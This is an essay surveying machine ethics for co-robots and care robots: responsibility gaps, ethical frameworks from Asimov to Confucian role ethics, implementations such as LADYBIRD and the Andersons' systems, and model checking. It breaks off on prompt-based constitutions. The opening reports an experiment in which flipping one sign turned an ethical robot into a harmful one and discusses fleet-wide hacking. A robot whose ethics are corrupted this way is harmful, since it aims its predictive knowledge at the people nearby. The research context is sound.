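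All three versions used the same prediction machinery. To help someone, a robot has to work out what would be good for that person and how they will react, and it needs the same knowledge to do harm effectively. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising". They infer that an unscrupulous manufacturer could build in subtle bad behaviour, that users or support engineers could choose bad settings where the ethics are adjustable, and, most seriously, that hackers could alter the rules of an entire fleet.

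Any robot can be hacked, but Vanderelst and Winfield consider robots with explicit ethics uniquely vulnerable because a few rules control so much of their behaviour. If someone deletes the distance threshold from a simple arm, it may hit the second worker by accident. But if someone reverses the sign in an arm that represents where people are and what would hurt them, it will aim for the hand.

The experiment shows less than that. The player was a robot programmed to follow every pointing gesture, whereas a person might stop trusting a helper that was wrong twice. The researchers wrote the program and could edit it, so their easy change doesn't show how hard it would be for an outsider to reach the same line of code in a commercial product. They argue, reasonably, that explicit ethics makes a robot more vulnerable, but they did not test this by trying to corrupt an ordinary robot for comparison.

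Obstacle avoidance ran on both robots throughout the experiment and stopped them if they came within half a metre of each other. The aggressive robot did its harm by pointing and never hit anybody. Safety functions that work independently of the moral program could likewise stop a corrupted robot arm from striking the second worker too hard, but they would not stop a corrupted care robot from recommending the wrong tablets.

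In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield still advocated ethical robots, with legislation to prevent misuse. By 2018 they had "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision-making into real robots in safety-critical roles, even under strong governance. They also changed their proposed safeguard, in which a robot checks its ethical rules against a secure server. In the 2016 version, a failed check disables the robot, while in the 2018 version it disables only the ethics and the robot keeps running. The 2018 arrangement makes sense only if the robot is safe without its ethics, which is another reason to adopt Poulsen's order of priority.

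### Who answers for the harm?

Suppose the arm has a moral program. The supervisor orders it to skip the slow-down, and the arm estimates that the second worker's hand is far enough away, gives some weight to the delay, and obeys. It breaks two of the worker's fingers. The supervisor says he relied on the arm to refuse if the order was dangerous. The engineers say they never chose this outcome, because the program had learned from examples how to weigh risk against delay. The company bought a certified product and followed the manual.

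A responsibility gap arises when a robot causes harm for which no person seems rightly answerable. Formosa and Ryan explain that the machine makes some decisions itself, so its developers and owners are not fully responsible for them, but the machine is not the kind of thing that can bear the remaining responsibility. They add that people tend to treat robots as responsible even when they clearly aren't, which lets the people at fault escape blame, and that nobody knows how to punish a robot.

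Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, would avoid the problem by having engineers deliberately not make robots moral agents. She holds that robots should remain tools in the service of their owners, who then remain responsible for what the robots do. She has provocatively said that robots should be slaves, and critics argue that if robots became moral agents, it would be wrong to keep them in servitude. Formosa and Ryan reply that a machine with limited moral skills and no consciousness has no claim to freedom. A co-robot that can weigh a delay against the risk of bruising someone would still be a tool. This reply doesn't address Bryson's concern about owners, who might blame a moral robot to avoid responsibility themselves.

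Deborah Johnson, whose work Sharkey summarizes, illustrates the same concern with a landmine. The people who designed and laid it are responsible for the explosion, even though they are far away when it happens. If a more sophisticated mine assessed the situation before exploding, people would still have made the rules it followed. Johnson therefore judges the artefact, its designer and its user together. The Andersons, who want ethical machines, also think blame should go to the human designers and builders, and they count it as an advantage that their machines cannot be morally responsible.

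Formosa and Ryan treat the gap as a practical problem that regulation or convention can close. A law could make manufacturers or owners fully liable, or all users could pay for compulsory insurance. They compare a robot's owner to a dog's owner, who may be held responsible for a bite despite not having full control of the animal. Either measure would compensate an injured worker, but Formosa and Ryan acknowledge what John Danaher calls a "retribution gap", because people also want to see someone punished and an insurance pool is not to blame for the injury. A factory worker may also want an admission that somebody should have acted differently, which liability without fault does not provide.

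Whether a moral program widens the gap depends on how engineers build it. With an ordinary arm, the chain of responsibility is fairly short. Somebody set the threshold, somebody had authority to change it, and a supervisor who removed it can't claim that he expected the arm to object. With a moral program, he can make that claim. If the program learned its judgements in a way that nobody can inspect, the engineers have an excuse too, which widens the gap. Byford concedes that a moral agent built with machine learning would be opaque in this way, however good its designers' intentions.

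The Andersons' approach could narrow the gap. They insist on an explicit principle that the robot can produce to justify its behaviour, and on a record of the agreed cases that led to each clause. After the accident, an investigator could find the clause that let the robot weigh a delay against a risk to fingers, and ask who approved it. An ordinary speed threshold contains a similar judgement, but it is only a number, and the reasons for it may be filed elsewhere or forgotten. Winfield wants every robot, moral or not, to be able to answer questions such as "why did you just do that?" The answer would help an investigator only if it described what actually caused the movement. A fluent explanation that the robot generated afterwards would make the cause harder to find.

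### Behaving acceptably and acting for moral reasons

People might want a robot to behave acceptably or to act for moral reasons, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two. A robot behaves acceptably if it does what a decent person would have it do, for whatever reason. It acts for moral reasons if it does so because of what is at stake for somebody. A cash machine pays out the correct sum, but not out of honesty. Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, hopes that robots will someday make good ethical decisions "on the basis of a moral understanding", at least in limited situations.

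Byford thinks that the difference between being moral and appearing moral hardly matters in practice. He compares it to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if nobody can tell its written answers from a person's. If a machine's conduct is indistinguishable from moral conduct, he argues, asking whether it is really moral is a dispute over words. Winfield disagrees. He says that stopping a distracted child from walking into a hole is moral because of the intention behind it. In his view, robots have no intentions of their own, but an ethical robot embodies its designers' intentions.

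Byford is right about any single action, since a hand is equally unhurt whether the arm avoids it for a good reason or a bad one. But reasons matter when people have to predict what the robot will do next. Two care robots may both leave a resident alone when she refuses lunch, one because it takes her wishes into account and the other because its program treats a closed mouth as a sign that the meal is over. Tests at lunchtime won't distinguish them, but they will behave differently when she refuses a bath, or when she closes her mouth because she is choking. A robot can process the right considerations without being conscious or caring, and one that does is more likely to behave well in untested cases. This gives engineers a reason to represent such considerations explicitly.

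A factory needs its robots to behave acceptably, and for most assembly work, well-chosen limits that nobody on the shop floor can switch off are enough. Adding moral reasoning to a robot arm would create another system that has to be verified and could be hacked, and it would let supervisors shift responsibility onto the robot. It would help in a few rare emergencies, but people are usually standing next to the machine when these happen. Better release mechanisms and better training would probably do more to help a worker whose hand is pinned.

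A robot in a care home also has to behave acceptably, and one that attends only to safety sometimes won't, as with Fossa's feeding robot. Good safety design is enough for a robot that only fetches and carries, but one that feeds people, reminds them about medicine or decides when to call a nurse has to take account of their wishes as well as their health. Limited explicit moral reasoning makes sense for that robot, subject to independent safety functions and with a nurse making the decisions that can wait. The Andersons themselves recommend keeping people involved where the ethics is in dispute. Residents may also want sincere kindness, and the home needs staff to provide it.

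None of this settles how much a refusal should count against a missed dose. Somebody has to decide that before the robot can weigh the two.

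## Which ethical framework could it follow?

Someone has to give a care robot an ethical framework before it can weigh a resident's refusal against a missed dose. Philosophers usually sort these frameworks into three families. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, deontologists by whether it conforms to duties or rules, and virtue ethicists by the character it expresses. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) adds particularism, whose supporters regard rules as rough guides and want to assess each situation afresh.

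The supervisor's order to skip the slow-down is a useful test of these frameworks if the arm can choose whether to obey. We assume here that the slow-down is an ordinary program setting that the arm's moral program can keep or drop, and that the protected safety functions would permit either speed.

### Fixed duties and Asimov's laws

The simplest framework is a short list of prohibitions. To follow the rule "never move at full speed while a person is in your space", a robot arm only has to detect whether somebody is there and measure its own speed. It refuses an order to move at full speed whatever the consequences of the delay, so the person in its space can rely on the rule, and an engineer can test it.

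Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that if a machine must follow its rules strictly, engineers have to write every exception into the rule, which makes it extremely long. Rules can also conflict. Suppose the arm must never move while someone's hand is between the part and the fixture, and must never leave anyone trapped. If the part pins the fitter's hand, the arm breaks the first rule by moving and the second by staying still.

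Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics deal with conflicts by ranking the rules. In summary:

1. A robot must not injure a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey people's orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so would break either of the other two.

"Runaround" (1942), the story that introduced the laws, describes a conflict that their ranking fails to settle. Two engineers on Mercury casually send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a place that turns out to be dangerous. Speedy is an expensive model with a strengthened Third Law, so it circles the deposit, unable either to obey or to retreat. One of the engineers must put himself in danger so that the First Law takes over. In *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues blame poor communication, arguing that the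 deadlock would not have arisen if the engineers had told Speedy that their lives might depend on the selenium.

Asimov wrote the laws for fiction, and they fail in several ways as a design for the robot arm. The First Law prohibits injury but doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. If a one-in-a-million risk counts, the arm can never move near people. If the law covers only injuries that are certain to happen, the arm obeys the supervisor. The law also protects the fitter and the second worker equally, so it gives no guidance when the arm can protect only one of them. The clause against allowing harm through inaction has no limit, so the arm would have to watch for every harm it could prevent, including harm from the fitter's bad posture. Under the Second Law, a passing visitor can give the arm orders, just as the supervisor can. Because obedience ranks above self-protection, a robot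 would have to walk off a cliff if somebody told it to, even by mistake.

Williams, Zhu and colleagues conclude in *The Confucian Matador* (2020) that programming a robot with a few universal principles of this kind is unlikely to work, because the principles are ambiguous and computing what they require is intractable.

In 2009, roboticists said they couldn't build in Asimov's laws because "they are in English – how the heck do you program that?" That objection no longer holds, because engineers can now give a language model written rules and ask whether an instruction violates them, as Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind did in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). They also point out that the First Law, which forbids a robot to injure anyone, would stop a robot surgeon from cutting a patient open to save his life. Their system therefore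 amends the law to require the robot to minimize harm. This change is sensible, but it replaces a prohibition with a comparison of outcomes. The arm would now have to compare the risk to the second worker with any harm the delay might do.

Immanuel Kant proposed testing a rule by whether one could want everybody to follow it. Loke (2021), in *Designed to Cooperate*, adapts the test for machines that share public spaces, so that each machine considers what it would want all of them to do. Hardly anybody would want every robot arm to speed up next to people whenever a supervisor is in a hurry, so the arm still slows down. But the result depends on how the rule is described. A rule that allows speeding up when the person's hand is well clear and a hospital urgently needs the part might pass. In Loke's game-theory examples, the machines apply the test by comparing payoffs, so even this test relies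 partly on consequences.

### Weighing the consequences

A consequentialist arm would list its options, estimate how each would affect everyone, and choose the one with the best expected total. Suppose that skipping the slow-down once saves 0.50 euros, and that an injury to the second worker costs 20,000 euros, including an amount for the pain. The arm estimates the risk of injury from the position of the hand and multiplies it by 20,000 euros.

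| Risk of injury | Expected loss | Gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | €2.00 | €0.50 | Decline |
| 1 in 40,000 | €0.50 | €0.50 | Either |
| 1 in 100,000 | €0.20 | €0.50 | Comply |

This method lets the arm respond to the size of the risk, show how it reached a decision, and move off a pinned hand without a special rule. But every number in the table depends on an unstated judgement that somebody has to make.

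If the cost of the injury were set at 100,000 euros instead of 20,000, the arm would decline in all three cases. Whoever enters this figure therefore decides how fast the arm may move next to people. Tolmeijer and colleagues note that different measures of well-being can lead to different decisions, and that simply adding up the results may be wrong.

The risk is just as hard to estimate, because the arm has to distinguish 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000. Engineers would need to see about 120,000 full-speed movements without an injury to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1 in 40,000. At 100 movements a day and 250 working days a year, that would take almost five years, and the second worker would be exposed to the risk throughout.

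Small risks also add up over repeated decisions. If each decision to comply carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of injury, the chance that somebody gets hurt over a year of 25,000 such decisions is about 22%. The company gains 12,500 euros over that year, against an expected injury cost of 5,000 euros. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, nearly all consequentialist machines assess each act separately. Rule utilitarians would instead look for the rule that does the most good over time. They might decide that the arm should always slow down, even though the calculation above favours speed, because workers can reach in confidently only if they know what the arm will do. The arm would then behave like one with a fixed duty to slow down, but for a different reason.

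Even if all the numbers were right, the second worker never agreed to the risk. The calculation weighs the worker's danger against the company's gain as if both belonged to one person. Sermanet and colleagues similarly warn that robots pursuing the greatest benefit to humanity may have unnecessary negative effects on individuals.

A consequentialist can reply that every factory exposes people to small risks without their consent to each one, and that banning all such risks would close every factory. This is true, but workers can at least learn about the usual risks and object to them, which they can't do with a calculation that the arm makes in a fraction of a second. A better consequentialist arm would also consider more options, such as asking the second worker to pull back for two seconds.

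### Duties that can outweigh one another

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross took a position between following fixed rules and weighing consequences. In 1930, he argued that people have several basic duties, including keeping promises, making amends, being just, helping others and not harming them. He gave none of them permanent priority and called them *prima facie* duties, meaning that each one binds us unless a weightier duty applies in the situation.

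An arm that followed Ross would have to recognize which duties a situation involves and how strong each one is. The supervisor's order creates something like a duty to keep an agreement, since the arm is there to do the company's work. The arm also has a duty to help the fitter by holding the part steady. The second worker has a claim not to be harmed, and justice counts against making one person bear the risk for another's gain. The arm would probably keep the slow-down and continue to hold the part. If the fitter's hand were pinned, the duty to help would be much stronger, and the arm might move.

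Ross also thought that an outweighed duty still creates an obligation. Someone who breaks a promise for a good reason, for example, owes the other person an explanation or some compensation. The arm could therefore tell the supervisor why it is keeping the slow-down and how long the delay will last.

Ross gave no formula for weighing the duties and left the decision to human judgement, which a robot lacks. If engineers give each duty a number and add up the numbers, the result is close to a consequentialist machine. If they rank the duties strictly, as Asimov did, the slightest risk of breaching the top duty overrides every duty below it. A third option is to infer the balance from cases on which people agree, as Susan and Michael Anderson do for care robots. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a fourth, in which the machine follows its rules until they conflict and then chooses the action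 with the best consequences. This is workable, but it means that all the hard cases are decided by calculating consequences.

### Character and care

A virtue ethicist would ask what a careful and fair-minded colleague would do in the arm's place. That colleague would slow down, and might tell the supervisor that saving two seconds doesn't justify risking someone's finger. To imitate this, the arm needs many examples of good conduct and a way to identify which features of a situation matter.

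Somebody then has to choose the role model, and an admired fitter with thirty years' experience may have stopped noticing how close the robot's arm comes. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that virtue depends partly on a person's reasons, so observers cannot establish it from a few actions. They also find it unclear whether a machine has a character at all. Few machine ethicists have tried to build virtuous machines, because rules are easier to program. Some argue that every virtue has a matching principle. If so, engineers can write down the principle instead.

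Care ethics comes from feminist philosophy and puts concern for other people ahead of general norms. A robot arm that followed it would adapt to the particular person reaching in. A tired apprentice might need more room than an experienced colleague. But the arm can take account of tiredness only if it monitors the apprentice, and the company could use the same data to judge the apprentice's work. The arm might also favour the fitter it has worked with for weeks over a second worker who has just arrived.

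Attention to the individual is more clearly an advantage in a care home. A resident may refuse lunch because her mouth is sore, because she is grieving or because she has decided to stop eating, and a good nurse would try to find out which. Williams and colleagues are sympathetic to both virtue and care ethics but find it unclear how engineers could turn either into computation.

### Roles at work

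Williams and colleagues prefer Confucian role ethics, a reading of Confucian thought in which people become good by fulfilling the responsibilities of their relationships. A parent, teacher or friend who does so develops the virtues that correspond to that role. They argue that this approach suits robots because robots enter human society in definite roles, usually within a hierarchy.

Classical Confucianism has five central relationships: parent and child, husband and wife, older and younger sibling, ruler and minister, and friend and friend. Only friendship is clearly applicable to robots, so Williams and colleagues propose a different set. A robot can be somebody's subordinate, property, teammate or friend, and it can stand to a person as expert to novice or the other way round. It has to represent who has which relationship with whom, when these relationships apply, and what counts as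 benevolent conduct in each. Williams and colleagues write a norm as a set of relationships plus conditions from which an action follows. For the arm, one such norm could be:

*{supervisor_of(S, arm), teammate_of(arm, W)} ∧ {reaching_in(W)} ⇒ keep_slow(arm)*

Here *S* is the supervisor and *W* the second worker. The arm stays slow if it has a supervisor and a teammate and the teammate is reaching in. Because a robot can be mistaken about any of this, each part of the norm has a lower and an upper bound on its probability. For example, the arm might put the probability that the person reaching in is a teammate rather than a visitor between 0.6 and 0.9.

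In Confucian ethics, a good subordinate does more than obey. Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020) draw on this tradition to argue that a robot must be willing to object when people propose to violate shared norms, even if objecting is impolite. The arm would therefore object to the supervisor's order, and it could appeal to its role by saying that a good teammate wouldn't speed up next to a colleague's hand. Roles also affect whose orders the robot has to follow.

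The weakness is that roles identify who the robot has obligations to, but not how strong those obligations are. The arm is the supervisor's subordinate and the second worker's teammate, roles that conflict in this case. The norm above resolves the conflict only because somebody ended it with "keep slow". Williams and colleagues allow designers to define benevolence through rules or a utilitarian calculation, which reintroduces the earlier frameworks. Wen, Han and Williams explicitly combine duties with roles in *Teacher, Teammate, Subordinate, Friend*.

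A company could also define the role in its own favour. The philosopher JeeLoo Liu's Confucian alternative to Asimov's laws puts fulfilling the robot's assigned role first and not inflicting the worst displeasure on people second. If the company defines the arm's role as keeping production moving, this order of priority supports the supervisor. Williams and colleagues consider Liu's laws more useful as guidelines for judging a robot's conduct than as rules to program into it.

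### A menu of moral settings

Oliver Bendel's "morality menu" lets the owner or user choose a machine's rules of conduct. A display lists the rules, and the user turns each one on or off with a slider. According to *The Birth of the Morality Menu*, Bendel had the idea in 2018. He drafted menus for the vacuum cleaner LADYBIRD and for a voice assistant that makes telephone calls. Three students then built a menu of nine rules for a chatbot called MOBO. One of these rules determines whether the chatbot threatens the person it is talking to, so users can evidently give a machine bad morals too.

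The care robot Lio got a prototype menu in 2022. Its sliders let people in care adapt the robot to their own moral and social ideas, as Bendel's *Abstracts* explains. *A CARE-MOMO for Lio* claims that this supports patients' autonomy and ensures their well-being. The claim about autonomy is more convincing, since a patient might turn off a reminder he needs to stay well. *Machine Ethics in Care* discusses a more ambitious version, in which the robot becomes its user's "moral avatar".

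A robot with a menu needs hardly any moral knowledge. It only has to identify its user and read the slider settings. That is not enough for the robot arm. If the supervisor controls the menu, a slider marked "slow down near people" is just another way of giving the same order. If the second worker controls it, the arm slows down, but the supervisor and the fitter have no say.

User settings make most sense when the person who chooses them also bears the consequences. A resident can decide whether Lio should chat during meals, but she shouldn't decide how fast it may drive past her neighbour's walking frame. Bendel's vacuum cleaner already has a similar limit, since its owner can choose what happens to spiders but not to ladybirds. A menu also contains only the rules its designer thought of, so the user's choice is never quite as free as it appears.

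### Comparing the verdicts

The frameworks differ less over the supervisor's order than over the pinned hand.

| Framework | Order to skip the slow-down | Fitter's hand is pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed prohibition | Declines at any risk | Stays still if the rule forbids movement |
| Asimov's laws | Depends on whether a small risk counts as injury | No clear answer, since moving and waiting may both harm |
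| Consequences | Declines above a risk of 1 in 40,000 | Moves if that reduces the expected harm |
| Ross's duties | Probably declines and explains why | Probably moves, because the duty to help is stronger |
| Virtue and care | Slows down as a considerate colleague would | Attends to the fitter and tries to help |
| Role ethics | Objects, and stays slow if teammates come first | Helps as a teammate, perhaps under the rescuer's direction |
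| User settings | Follows whoever set the slider | Has no answer unless somebody foresaw the case |

Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, found a similar pattern of partial agreement. They asked ethics experts to apply utilitarian, Kantian, care and virtue ethics to a robot that sorts pills with an older adult and a robot that plays a game with a child. When the adult and the child were both performing badly, the experts applying most of the frameworks were conservative about deceiving the adult in the high-risk pill task. Ordinary adults surveyed separately were also conservative about this. The study covered only two scenarios, but it supports the idea that designers can sometimes agree on what a robot should do when the stakes are high without first agreeing on a theory.

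### Putting a framework into a machine

Engineers also have to decide how to build the framework into the machine. The usual classification distinguishes top-down, bottom-up and hybrid design. Tolmeijer and colleagues take it from Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach.

In top-down design, people start with a theory or a set of principles and translate it into instructions. They could program the arm with a duty not to endanger anyone and then define "endanger" by speed and distance. The arm's behaviour is predictable, and an inspector can read the rule. But principles are seldom precise enough for a machine, and translating them may lose some of their meaning. A definition based on speed and distance, for example, omits the danger of dropping the part.

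In bottom-up design, the machine learns from examples that people have labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. This can capture distinctions that nobody has put into words. But if engineers train the arm on recordings from a factory where supervisors routinely push for speed, it may learn that it's acceptable to keep moving when someone reaches in. The workers in those recordings put up with this, but they don't necessarily think it's right.

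A hybrid design combines the two. Engineers might fix a few duties in advance and let the arm learn from cases how to balance them. They then need to specify which prevails when a learned judgement contradicts a fixed duty. A machine can learn duties from examples, and engineers can program a cost-benefit formula by hand, so the method doesn't determine the framework.

Sermanet and colleagues use bottom-up methods to write explicit rules. Their system starts with photographs of ordinary homes and offices. One model suggests a change that makes the scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and another edits the photograph. The first model then describes good and bad actions in the scene and writes rules against the bad ones. The system can merge thousands of these rules into a "constitution", which people review and edit before a robot uses it.

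One of these constitutions fits the robot arm well. It requires a robot not to swing its arm at high speed near any person, to move slowly and predictably around people, and to avoid dropping objects from a height. Another requires the robot both to follow instructions carefully and to put people's safety first, so its rules can still conflict.

The system can also look for exceptions automatically by inventing a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, amending the rule, and repeating. After ten rounds, the rules tended to be general and wordy. The constitution that agreed best with human judgements ran to about 300,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel. A fitter could in theory read it and object to a clause, but few will read a document that long.

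### Who chooses?

The supervisor should not choose the framework, because otherwise the framework could not protect anybody from the supervisor's orders. Briggs and colleagues observe that a robot that rejects orders on moral grounds puts the standards of an organization or society above the intentions of the person giving the orders. Each of the obvious candidates for setting those standards has a weakness.

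The manufacturer understands the machine but not the workplace, and sells the same arm to factories with very different jobs. The employer knows the workplace but gains the 0.50 euros whenever the arm speeds up. The workers bear the risk and know how people really do the job, but they may disagree, and they can't consent for the temporary worker who starts next month. Legislators can protect people who have no say in the factory, though their rules are general and slow to change. The user knows their own preferences best but has no right to put somebody else's fingers at risk.

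Letting the public choose would not avoid these problems. *Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences in Ethics of Self-Driving Cars* criticizes the use of data from the Moral Machine Experiment, an online game about crash dilemmas, because the design of such an experiment can influence its results and because law and public morality limit what researchers may conclude from people's preferences. A majority might also vote for faster robot arms because most of its members will never have to work within reach of one.

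It makes more sense to divide the choice. The law can set a minimum that no contract or slider may undercut, including a limit on the risks an employer may impose for speed. The manufacturer can build the framework and disclose the values in it, such as the weight given to an injury. The employer and the workers' representatives can then agree on stricter rules for their own site, while a resident or fitter can adjust settings that affect nobody else. Sermanet and colleagues also reject a single constitution for all robots. They point out that a factory might want its robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital may need robots that work close to people.

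A manufacturer still influences a co-robot's ethics when users can adjust them through a morality menu, because it decides which sliders exist and how they are set on delivery. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2025) describes relationships between people and conversational AI as "layered" because the provider is a third party that shapes the interaction. The same is true of the co-robot's manufacturer.

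### Moral disagreement and uncertainty

People from different cultures disagree about what is right, so a manufacturer that ships one framework worldwide will impose some people's values on others. Briggs and colleagues note that cultures differ in their norms and in how much weight they give each one, although people's expectations of robots seem to be the same across cultures in some life-and-death dilemmas. The issue can arise even in small tasks. In a live demonstration by Sermanet and colleagues, a program refused to approve cutting an egg because its constitution included a rule to avoid harming living things. The researchers did not consider this a plain error, because some people think it is wrong to use animals for food.

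A defender of moral robots can reply that a robot doesn't need a universal ethics to work in a limited setting. The fitter, the second worker and the supervisor only have to agree that the arm should slow down when a hand is near. They can accept this rule for different reasons, even if they disagree about ethical theory or other moral questions. This is a good reply for an assembly cell, where there are few tasks and the same people meet every day.

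But a local norm can be bad. A crew that takes pride in working fast may agree to drop the slow-down, and a new colleague may be afraid to object, so the legal minimum is necessary. Local agreement is also harder to reach in a care home. Residents may have different ideas about modesty, prayer or who should be told about an illness, and a majority vote should not decide how a robot helps somebody undress. Individual settings are more appropriate there.

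Moral uncertainty is a separate problem from disagreement, because a designer may not know which framework is correct even without disagreeing with anyone. One response is to give each framework a probability, as with uncertainty about facts. Suppose the designer is 80% confident in weighing consequences and 20% confident in a strict duty not to endanger people. At an injury risk of 1 in 100,000, speeding up is worth 0.30 euros on the first view and is a serious wrong on the second. Euros and wrongs have no common unit, so the designer can't simply calculate an average. Slowing down is still the reasonable choice, because it loses only 0.30 euros each time if the designer is mistaken about the strict duty.

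This argument works because the arm has an easy option that hardly any framework condemns. Some machine ethicists go further and say that a machine should not act autonomously where people disagree about what is right. Tolmeijer and colleagues answer that a decision not to act is a moral decision too. For example, an arm that stands still on a pinned hand leaves the hand trapped. When the resident refuses her tablets, a robot that keeps insisting overrides her wishes, but if it gives up, she may become ill. Calling a nurse is often the best option, but it may breach her confidentiality. The home therefore has to choose a setting for the robot, preferably with the resident while she is well enough to discuss it.

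## How well have machines followed an ethical framework?

Once the home has chosen a setting, the robot still has to follow it. A robot may misapply a good rule, for instance because it hasn't noticed that the resident refused her tablets. It may also apply a rule correctly and still do the wrong thing, because nobody foresaw the case. By 2020, researchers had built or designed dozens of moral machines, mostly with explicit rules and formulas. More recently, engineers have used large language models to control robots. These models can apply rules written in plain English to almost any scene, but they are much harder to check.

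### A decision tree for a vacuum cleaner

Bendel's animal-friendly vacuum cleaner LADYBIRD is about as simple as a moral machine can be. Bendel (2017), in *LADYBIRD*, set out its morality as an annotated decision tree, a diagram of questions in which numbered notes justify each branch. Suppose a ladybird is crossing the kitchen floor. The robot would decide roughly as follows:

1. It checks whether anything is in its path. If not, it goes on vacuuming.
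2. It checks whether the object is an animal. A colour sensor detects red and a pattern-recognition program finds dots, but a piece of pizza can also be red with dots, so an image-recognition program examines the whole object.
3. It checks the animal's size. A cat won't fit into the suction opening, but a ladybird will.
4. It checks whether the owner has made an exception for this kind of animal, as some owners do for spiders.
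5. It stops in front of the ladybird and, if somebody is at home, reports the problem. For some species it could also try to scare the animal away.

A flow chart without notes would produce the same movements. The notes add the reasons, some moral and others about cost or safe operation, and the manufacturer can print them in the manual. A buyer who disagrees with the reasons can choose a different model.

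Most of the technical difficulty is in the second step. If the image-recognition program mistakes the ladybird for a crumb, the ladybird dies even though the decision tree works correctly. Bendel published the design before his students had built the prototype, so he could not report how many insects it spared. He also deliberately chose an easy subject, since few people are troubled by sorting animals by size and species, though almost everyone would be if human beings were sorted this way.

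### Simulating what happens next

A decision tree covers only the situations its designer included. In Robohub's *Ethical robots* (2013), two years after writing that robots cannot be ethical, Alan Winfield outlined a robot that could predict the results of its own actions. It simulates each possible next action, as the robot in the shell-game experiment later did, and blocks any that prove unsafe. Its ordinary controller then chooses from the rest. Winfield argued that engineers could extend this safety system into an ethical one surprisingly easily, by having the robot also predict which of its actions would minimize harm to a person nearby. The robot could then go to help that person, which the safety system alone would not make it do.

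Winfield's group later tried the idea with small wheeled robots, some of which stood in for people heading towards a hole. When one stand-in was in danger, the ethical robot drove into its path and turned it away. When two were in danger at once, the ethical robot sometimes saved one, but in other runs it switched back and forth between them and reached neither in time. It chose again at every moment, and the two rescues were worth about the same, so a small movement by either stand-in could change its choice. A rule to finish a rescue once started would have helped, but a score for expected harm doesn't include such a rule. The robot arm could switch back and forth between the fitter and the second worker in the same way.

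Winfield described his design as an implementation of Asimov's First and Third Laws. Tolmeijer and colleagues classify the resulting robot as consequentialist because it compares outcomes. Both descriptions are reasonable, since a program can implement a list of laws by comparing consequences. It therefore isn't enough to ask a manufacturer which framework its robot follows.

### Learning the balance from ethicists

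Susan and Michael Anderson began in 2004 with two programs, "Jeremy", which weighed consequences, and "W.D.", which weighed Ross's duties. A person had to specify how much each duty counted in W.D., but the Andersons' later medical system learned this from cases. Each case described a choice, such as whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment or try again to persuade him, and how much each option would benefit him, harm him or respect his wishes. Ethicists had judged which option was right, and the program searched for a principle that reproduced their judgments.

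The Andersons applied the learned principle to a care robot that reminds people to take their medicine. When a resident refuses a tablet, the robot first respects her decision. The expected harm from the missed dose grows as the hours pass, and when it outweighs her refusal under the principle, the robot notifies a doctor or nurse. Somebody has to tell the robot beforehand how harmful a missed dose would be and how quickly the harm would develop.

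This gives the robot a defensible answer to how much a refusal counts, but the answer depends on the quality of the cases and the ethicists' judgements. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues, the Andersons compared their 2006 medical system with expert judgements but demonstrated a 2008 system only on example scenarios. Agreement with ethicists shows only that the principle fits their judgements, not that a robot in a real bedroom will recognize a refusal.

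### Forty-eight machines and few tests

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, followed up the references, and found 48 ethical machines that somebody had built or described in enough detail to build. These included 15 systems based on duties, nine based on consequences, and two based on particularism. None relied on virtue ethics alone. Another 12 combined several approaches. Tolmeijer and colleagues were surprised to find so few hybrids, because earlier writers had argued that a single classical theory would not be enough.

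More than half of the systems were either not evaluated or evaluated only informally, often with a few examples in which the system gave a sensible answer. Of the rest, about half were tested and half were given a formal proof. Only about a quarter of the machines used a robot, real or simulated. The field had not agreed on tasks, benchmarks or correct answers. Testers could compare a machine's answers with expert opinion, popular opinion or the law, but experts disagree, majorities have endorsed slavery, and the law permits most lies.

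Only 27% of the machines in the survey processed their input automatically. For the others, a person first had to describe the situation in the program's terms, for example by entering that the patient "refuses" and that the harm would be "moderate", and so had already made much of the moral judgment. A robot on a ward has to make that judgment itself, from a camera image and some muffled speech.

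Tolmeijer and colleagues add that the difficulty of evaluation may matter less in practice than in theory, because dilemmas like the runaway trolley are rare and people largely agree about how to behave in ordinary situations. Designers can therefore limit their machines to ordinary situations. This is good advice for a robot arm that has to slow down near a person's hand.

### What engineers can prove

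A large advantage of the older machines is that engineers can sometimes prove what they will do. One way is to use a model checker, a program that checks whether any state another program can reach breaks a given requirement. Dennis and colleagues, for example, used model checkers on ethical machines in 2015 and 2016. Engineers can also write a logical proof, by hand or with software, that the requirement follows from the program's rules.

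A simplified version of the robot arm shows how this works. In each control cycle, someone is either near the arm or not, the arm is either fast or slow, and the supervisor's order to skip the slow-down is either in force or not, which makes eight combinations. The program sets the speed to slow whenever it detects someone near, whatever the supervisor has ordered. The engineers use the model checker to check that the arm is never fast while someone is near.

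The checker finds a counterexample in which the arm is moving fast with nobody near, the second worker reaches in, and the arm stays fast until the next control cycle. No program can slow the arm before it detects the hand, so the engineers change the requirement so that the arm must be slow by the cycle after someone comes near. The checker now confirms this for all eight combinations, including those in which the supervisor's order is in force. A hundred test runs might have missed the counterexample, and they could not have shown that there are no others.

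The proof covers only what the engineers put into it. It assumes that the sensor detects the hand, the brakes work and "slow" is slow enough. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that such proofs presuppose a correct and widely accepted specification. If the company specified that the arm must always obey the supervisor, a model checker could also prove that the arm does so.

### A constitution in the prompt

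Engineers give a robot a constitution by putting its written rules at the beginning of the model's prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. The rules don't change the model itself, so a company can edit them in an afternoon without retraining it.

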